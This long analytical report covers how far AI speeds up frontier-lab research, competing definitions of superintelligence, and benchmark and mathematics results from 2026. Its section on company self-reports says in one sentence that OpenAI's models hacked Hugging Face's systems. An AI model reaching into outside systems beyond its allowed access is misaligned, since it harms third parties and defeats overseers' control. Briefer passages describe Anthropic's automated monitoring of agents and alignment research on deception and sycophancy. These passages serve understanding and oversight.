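If a project's time is split evenly between researchers' own work and waiting for experiments, making the work twelve times as fast makes the whole project only 1.85 times as fast. If waiting takes only a tenth of the time, the project becomes 5.7 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to code: if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and nobody has published how Anthropic's research time is actually divided between work and waiting.

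People still did an essential part of the work. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers, and a summary by Globaia adds that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described only "signs of life" in such independent work.

### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research its Claude models do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of several figures that all the leading companies could publish. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at level 3 may do large parts of a task under close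 direction, and that at level 4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of the measured work by August, up from 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5.

Some of the jump from 1% to 26% in five months may come from where the line between levels 3 and 4 falls. If many tasks were already close to the top of level 3, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them to level 4 at once. The estimate is also an early attempt, which Anthropic based on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work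 carries a risk. More importantly, the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure its share of the progress, because a model might lead hundreds of routine experiments while a person makes the one decision that determines whether they were worth running.

Supervision has changed along with the work, and people now rely heavily on AI systems to find the cases that need their attention. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automated monitors screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

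Anthropic also tests directly how well its models could substitute for its own researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. But on the general index, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month's normal progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built it for internal work. If so, a company could get much better at automating research without a similar gain in its models' general scores.

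OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that its systems were completing tasks that would take staff days. Like time horizons, this describes the length of the tasks a system can finish, and a system that finishes long tasks may still be no help in deciding which ones to do. Automation also caused a new kind of delay at OpenAI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

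### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing over a growing share of AI development to AI, but adds that the company has not reached full recursive self-improvement and that this is not inevitable. A loop would sustain itself if each better model sped up research enough to produce the next improvement at least as quickly, without needing ever more outside help. METR's findings support one part of this loop, that better models seem to speed up the company's research, but provide much less evidence about the size of the speedup.

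Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If AI has given research a single lasting boost, they will gain about 20 points again next year. If each better model speeds up research further, they might gain 40. The two cases look the same at first, and one year of data with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too little to tell them apart. In Turing's atomic pile analogy, k is the ratio of each gain to the one before. Estimating it requires at least two successive gains, and METR has measured only one change of pace.

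There are hints that the speed-up is continuing. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further. Its researchers also saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress within the next 12 months, although their view of these limits changed several times during the visit. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of released models alone could still fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models' scores do count against a brief jump, but they are also consistent with a pace that doubled once and then stayed at that level.

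METR ruled out a faster increase in training computation as the cause, but it didn't show that progress would continue if computation stopped increasing. Anthropic was adding chips throughout, and it could also hire people and learn from its rivals' published work. If progress needs all of these, it depends partly on investors and chip manufacturers. Judging whether software could keep improving on a fixed supply of chips requires knowing the returns to research, r, which the public part of METR's assessment doesn't provide.

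There is also no second Anthropic that did the same research without AI. Comparing the company with its own past can't separate the effect of AI from other changes, and its rivals can't serve as an AI-free comparison because they use AI too. A trial could randomly assign some research teams to work without AI for a few months, but this would slow them down in a competitive industry. Observing several companies over several generations of models would be more practical. It would show whether the pace of research keeps rising with each generation, and whether it rises most at the companies where AI does the largest share of the work.

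### Doing research and judging it

Two experiments from August 2026 separate carrying out research from deciding what research is worth doing, which Anthropic's figures don't. Models performed very differently in the two experiments. Both concern alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in an AI model, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Public tests already existed for each failure. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores without much harm to its general abilities. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained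 for and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and the best automated methods beat theirs. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't help. The comparison with the researchers is somewhat uneven, because they got one attempt each, while the agents' result is the best of what they produced. But where a test can pick out the best of many attempts, a company can use the same advantage in practice by running as many agents as it can afford.

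In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a part of research that has no such test. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. To get a reliable standard, Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. A model had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

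The team estimates that other researchers would agree with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on about 55 of 92 pairs, or 60%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of several models, so its small lead over chance could be luck. It agreed 69% of the time on 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. They think future models could close the gap.

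Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on the test of judgement, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. That is too much uncertainty to tell reliably which model judges best.

The researchers' preferences are also only a proxy for which project would have worked. A model could in principle score badly because its judgement is better than theirs. But if the model and the researchers both had good judgement, they should agree more often than chance, even if they disagreed about many cases.

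This contrast is surprising because in the earlier experiments, checking an answer was usually easier than producing it. A likely explanation is that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' tests did the checking for the agents. Without those tests, a model has to recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it. This ability matters more as models take over more of the research, because if experiments become very fast to run, more of a project's success depends on choosing the right ones.

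The selection formula shows roughly how little a poor judge adds. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With an ordinary prompt, the older open model Llama-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound, but also about 95% of the unsound ones. If a fifth of all proposals were sound, choosing only those it accepted would raise the share of sound proposals from 20% to just 21%. With a more critical prompt, it rejected over half of the unsound proposals and a quarter of the sound ones, which would raise the share to about 30%.

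People can supply the missing judgement for now, but they may also overlook mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then be confident that the next model is safe when it isn't. The same could happen in research on making models more capable, although the next model's test scores will often show when a method doesn't work.

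Good judgement is also difficult to train with the methods that worked for mathematics. A Lean proof passes or fails soon after the model writes it, whereas a research direction may take months to succeed, and it may fail only because someone carried it out badly. Each project therefore provides one slow and unreliable reward. Companies could train models on records of past projects, but those records cover only the projects that somebody chose to pursue.

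## Definitions: where the line to superintelligence is drawn

An AI system that chose research projects as well as the best scientists do, and finished them much faster, would be superintelligent by some definitions and not by others. The definitions differ in which tasks count, which humans the AI is compared with, what tools and time those humans get, and whether the standard rises as people's tools improve.

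These details can move the line a long way. A pocket calculator is better at long multiplication than almost anyone working in their head, but it has no advantage over people who may use calculators too.

### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known modern definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest, as quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion. Unlike Good, who took the cleverest person alive as his measure, Bostrom didn't specify which humans he meant, and he put no number on "greatly".

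Bostrom had been stricter in a 1998 essay, which required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because they aren't single intellects and do some things worse than one person, such as holding a conversation. By 2014 he allowed groups to count, and he described three forms that superintelligence could take.

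A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagined a copy of a human mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, four years of work would take about three and a half hours, provided that the thesis needs no experiments.

A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current systems include large companies and the whole of science. Bostrom deliberately tied the standard to the early twenty-first century. He remarked that humanity today might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when perhaps a thousandth as many people were alive.

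A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. This form is the hardest to define, and Bostrom explained it by comparing people with other animals. A thousand chimpanzees thinking a thousand times faster would presumably still not discover calculus. A quality superintelligence would have an advantage over people similar to the one people have over chimpanzees.

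Bostrom argued that the distinction matters less in the long run, because a system of any one form could develop the technology to build the others. This is plausible only if fast or numerous minds of ordinary quality can find the ideas needed to build better minds, which is the same disputed claim about universality.

### From the best person to a whole research field

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single line with a series of levels. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The levels apply separately to narrow and general systems, so AlphaFold is rated superhuman but narrow. Artificial superintelligence, the highest level for general systems,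 must outperform all humans at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so for English prose Morris and colleagues would compare a system with adults who are fluent in English. That makes "competent" a higher standard than the median of the whole population, which is close to zero for most skills, such as reading X-rays.

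The top level compares the system with one person at a time. A system slightly better than the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law would reach that level, even if an ordinary team of chemists could still do better. Genewein and colleagues therefore set a higher standard. An AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so they compare it with what a large, well-organised group of people could achieve, whether through its best member or through teamwork.

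People become more capable as their tools improve, so the human standard that a superintelligence must beat keeps rising. Most definitions ignore this. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues therefore fixed the tools and the time. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps ten times or more. At ten times the speed, a system compared with 30,000 experts would have one year to do better than 300,000 person-years of work.

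Nobody can run this comparison, but history gives a rough idea of it in a few fields. Between 2010 and 2020, structural biologists added about 100,000 measured structures to the public archive of protein shapes. By July 2022, AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because predictions aren't measurements and AlphaFold had learned from the measured structures. Still, Genewein and colleagues have this sort of margin in mind, and their definition requires it in virtually every field at once.

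They considered an alternative, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent when it performs practically the same alone as it does together with a large group of people.

Chess programs surpassed the best person years before they surpassed the best person working with a program, which shows how far apart these standards can be. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Eight years later, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, so human judgement was still useful.

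Genewein and colleagues prefer their first definition to the obsolescence standard for two reasons. The obsolescence standard is higher, and could be much higher if people keep amplifying their abilities with AI long after machines have overtaken them. It can also wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete once they could add no useful thinking, when somebody would still have to decide which results are worth having.

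### A scale with no line on it

Any of these standards has to turn performance on many tasks into one judgement. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom later worked on the Google DeepMind report, proposed a formula that does this for every task a computer could simulate. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Here E is the set of all computable environments, each with its own rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

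Suppose there were only three tasks, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that does the 3-bit task perfectly and fails the others scores 0.125. An agent that gets half marks on the 3-bit task and does the others perfectly scores only about 0.095, although it is more versatile. The real sum includes infinitely many tasks, but the simplest ones still have most of the weight.

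No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, for any computable agent, some odd choice of language puts its score close to the maximum. Genewein and colleagues say they use the score to make sense of the idea that intelligence can keep increasing as a system is tested on ever broader sets of tasks, not as a literal measure.

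The top of the scale is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which gets the highest possible score by construction. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach its score from below. The formula doesn't mark where humans fall on the scale or where superintelligence begins, just as no exact temperature separates a warm day from a hot one. Genewein and colleagues accept this and need only a large gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, without an exact score for either.

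Where to draw the line is only partly a matter of convention, because some thresholds would have consequences whatever people called them. For example, if AI systems became good enough at research to keep improving without more outside help, the nature of progress would change. That could happen well before or well after a system is better than humans at most things.

### Lines for forecasters and lawmakers

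The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, needed thresholds that it could put into a forecasting model. The version it published in December 2025 has several milestones. An "automated coder" can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, and a "superhuman AI researcher" can replace its human researchers as well. A later milestone is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes last. If M is the ability of the median professional at a task, B that of the best human and A that of the AI, then superintelligence requires

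$$A - B \;\ge\; 2\,(B - M)$$

at virtually all cognitive tasks. This gives "greatly exceeds" a number. If the median chess professional has a rating of 2,500 and the best player 2,850, the bar is 3,550.

The number depends on the scale, though. Suppose the median professional takes ten hours to do a job and the best takes two. The gap is eight hours, so a system would have to finish 16 hours faster than the best person, which is impossible. If the gap is measured as a ratio instead, the best person is five times as fast as the median, so the system has to be 25 times as fast as the best person and finish in about five minutes. Chess has an agreed scale in Elo ratings, but most work does not.

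The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, defines superintelligence more simply, as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories listed in *Superintelligence ban* include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) to halt the construction of AI data centres quotes this call. "All humans" is ambiguous because it can mean each person individually or everyone working together. These two readings are about as far apart as Morris's top level and the research field of Genewein and colleagues.

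A criminal law has to define superintelligence more precisely than a public appeal does, because people need to know what they may not build. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. An earlier outline by Sanders and Casar, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, used a much wider definition, which covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Neither wording makes clear whether "human" means the average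 person or the best.

The bill also bans any system with at least one of six "precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) names two of them, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

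Each of these is easier to test for than superiority in most domains, and a regulator could act before a superintelligence existed. But the list may also cover much that is not superintelligence. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as hacking and automating research. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. It is debatable whether the doubled pace that METR estimates at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, a term the present bill uses once without defining.

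The bill also sets a threshold that anyone with the training records can check. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would pause work on "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department has set rules. Training computation is only a loose guide to ability, though. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet the model was a strong enough base for R1-Zero's results in mathematics.

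A British bill defines superintelligence without comparing AI to humans. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill uses the term for AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Under this definition, a system that was good only at hacking might qualify, while one that surpassed everyone at science might not if it had no means of resisting the authorities.

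Other uses of the word are looser still. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that a superintelligence may be able to set its own goals, which concerns independence as much as ability. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, describes AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", a standard that a system would fail if humans matched it in even one respect. In September 2026 President Trump announced that US government documents would say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". His administration has yet to define the term, according to Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*, and if it simply replaces the old one, it will include simple systems such as spam filters.

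### A thousand median experts

Suppose a system is exactly as good as the median expert in every field, from tax law to organic chemistry, and its owner runs 1,000 copies, each working fifty times as fast as a person. If the copies worked the same hours as a person, around 2,000 a year, they would do 50,000 years of expert work in a year. If they worked around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, they would do about 219,000.

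| Definition | Tasks | Which humans | Their tools and time | Is the system superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, speed | Everything a human intellect can do | One person | Not fixed | Yes |
| Bostrom, collective | Many very general domains | Any existing group | Those of the early 21st century | No |
| Bostrom, quality | Those of a human mind | People in general | Not fixed | Probably not |
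| Morris and colleagues, top level | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Every individual | Not fixed | One copy, no; all together, on some tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all | Tens of thousands of experts | Ten years, 2010 technology | No |
| Human obsolescence | Virtually all | A large group using the system | Whatever exists, so the standard moves | No |
| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best person, by a set margin | Not fixed | No |
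| Statement on Superintelligence | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "All humans" | Not fixed | Not if it means everyone together |
| US bill | Most domains | Not specified | Not fixed | Yes, against the average person |
| British bill | Overcoming human authorities | None | None | Impossible to tell from its skills alone |

Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence is the easiest to satisfy, because it doesn't require better ideas than a person has. The copies would not meet his collective form, because 50,000 more researchers of middling quality would not vastly outperform the nearly nine million full-time researchers the world had in 2018, by UNESCO's count. The quality form is harder to judge. Each copy is no smarter than the median expert in any one field, but it has expertise in every field, which no human does. A mind that knew both virology and contract law to a professional standard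 might see connections that nobody else does.

On Morris's ladder, a single copy is "competent", three levels below the top, because it matches the median of people who have the skill. Whether a thousand fast copies together beat the best person depends on the task. They would translate a library faster than any person could, but if a task depends on one excellent idea, having many copies may not be enough. In 1999 Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had a day to choose it. Most of them were amateurs. A thousand professionals with fifty times as long to think would have been much harder to beat, but they might still have lost.

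By the standard of Genewein and colleagues, the copies are slightly too slow on a job that divides neatly, because they need about 1.4 years of continuous work to match what 30,000 experts do in ten. Against 20,000 experts, they would finish in eleven months, which is fast enough. On a job that is one long chain of reasoning, extra people hardly help, and each copy gets through ten years of thought in at most 73 days. The system fails the standard on the quality of its work, because the human group may recruit the best minds in the world, while the copies are all average experts with the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues do allow that a system at expert level in every area would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, between human-level AI and their own standard.

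By the AI Futures Project's definition, the system falls far short of superintelligence because it hasn't even matched the best person. But it would very likely count as an automated coder, an early milestone. The US bill would still ban it, because a thousand tireless AI researchers can certainly accelerate AI research. People who agree on everything the system can do could therefore classify it as superintelligent, illegal or an early step, depending on which definition they use.

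### Better minds or better equipment?

Some critics think that all these lines rest on a mistaken picture of intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained power through technology. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, but their knowledge and machines would make them look superintelligent to those ancestors. On this view, a computer that thinks fast and forgets nothing is another tool that makes the people who use it more capable. David Deutsch's theory leads to a similar conclusion, because no kind of intelligence could be higher than that of a reasoner that can already explain anything explicable.

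One reply is that much of this equipment can't be added to a person. Faster computers help people, but a scientist who has one still reads a few hundred words a minute and can attend only one meeting at a time. People therefore remain the slow part of any team they belong to. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of AI systems that grow with computing power: they can take in several books in seconds, hold far more in working memory, and copy themselves exactly, including their memories. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their parameters.

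A difference of degree can matter too. Chess programs follow the same rules as people and search for the same sort of advantage, but a grandmaster who overrules one now usually chooses a worse move. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that chess is a closed game, whereas power in the world also depends on money, law and access, which people can withhold. That is a good argument about who will control advanced AI systems, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could be much more capable than the people controlling them.

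Another objection is that "better than humans at everything" poorly captures the abilities that matter. Some tasks can't be done better than people already do them. A careful child, for example, can play noughts and crosses perfectly. The more serious problem is that a system that could design a dangerous virus but couldn't write a good novel would fail most of the definitions above. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed watching instead for AI that can automate the work of advancing science and technology, regardless of its other abilities. A year later he argued that even human-level systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, far more than the thousand copies mentioned above.

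Defenders of the broad definition can reply that missing abilities matter more than they seem to, because the tasks AI can't do limit how much it can speed up a whole project. A list of important abilities may omit the one that most limits progress, which is less likely with a definition that covers "virtually all tasks". The broad definition is therefore better for judging whether people are still needed, while lists like those in the two bills are better for judging whether a system is dangerous.

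Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right about forecasting, the reason may have little to do with intelligence. If the best possible forecast gives a candidate a 55% chance, no system can improve on it, and Genewein and colleagues agree that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Persuasion is a better test because nobody knows how persuasive a system could be.

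## Measurements: current systems against people and groups of people

By late 2026 there were enough comparisons between AI systems and people to judge some of these thresholds, though most cover work that is easy to grade.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon puts models and people on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the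 results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t = h. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring that would require many more very short tasks.

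The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. On the coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

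METR needed new tasks because its old set contained few long ones. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the other 26. By May, it was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves working with or against anyone else, and few depend on careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can finish a day's programming is plainly a different tool from one that can finish an hour's. But the clean tasks probably do make the models look more capable than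 they are. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

### The same measure on real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks people delegate.

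These two rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. A difference in whose time is measured could explain much of the gap. METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert in the particular field might need as little as a tenth of the time. At that speed, a 27-hour task would take the expert less than three hours.

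The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Applying the formula above to OpenAI's two October rates also gives roughly 15 minutes, with β at about 0.66. Success on real work therefore falls fairly slowly as tasks get longer, but agents also fail at many short tasks.

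Naam thinks this shows that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work. It does show that a 27-hour horizon is no evidence that a model can work unsupervised for a day at an AI company. But an unreliable agent can still be very valuable to someone who checks its work. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model.

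### Problems that had defeated everyone

A time horizon, however long, can't show that a model is better than every person, because it is measured on tasks that people can do. Open problems in mathematics don't have this limit. The best mathematicians have already tried them, sometimes for generations, and others can check a proof no matter who or what found it.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than n, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

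By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It says that if such a rule stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, other polynomials can undo it. To check a counterexample, one calculates the stretching factor and finds two inputs that give the same output, so the rule cannot be undone. Few results show a wider gap between verifying an answer and generating it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that checking the counterexample is extremely quick but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

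Two results in theoretical computer science followed in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. For example, a known method can split any network into two groups with at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links between them, and no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

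On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large grid with a modest number of additions and multiplications. The proofs establish that the permanent cannot be calculated with a similarly modest number. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both proofs come with versions that the proof assistant Lean can check.

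### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the most famous of these problems three days earlier, after working with Claude for about six weeks. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from the so-called trivial ones, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its predicted value.

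According to Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude started with more than a bare statement of the problem. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a much simpler setting, and he identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument about an easier version of the hypothesis. That argument relies on repeated zeros, which mathematicians normally detect by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in long chains of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using about √X steps for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

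The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Lean can confirm that each step follows, but not that the theorem it proves is the intended one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They then ran separate proof checkers on the proof, which also confirmed that it used no extra assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

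No person fully understands the proof yet, so it is too early to say how new its ideas are. Their novelty matters for Lerchner's abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI can combine human concepts but not form basic new ones. In October OpenAI had proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who found that this earlier proof used many ideas people had already toyed with. At first glance, the full proof looked quite different to him. If mathematicians find a new concept in the full proof, they will still have to work out how much of that concept came from Claude.

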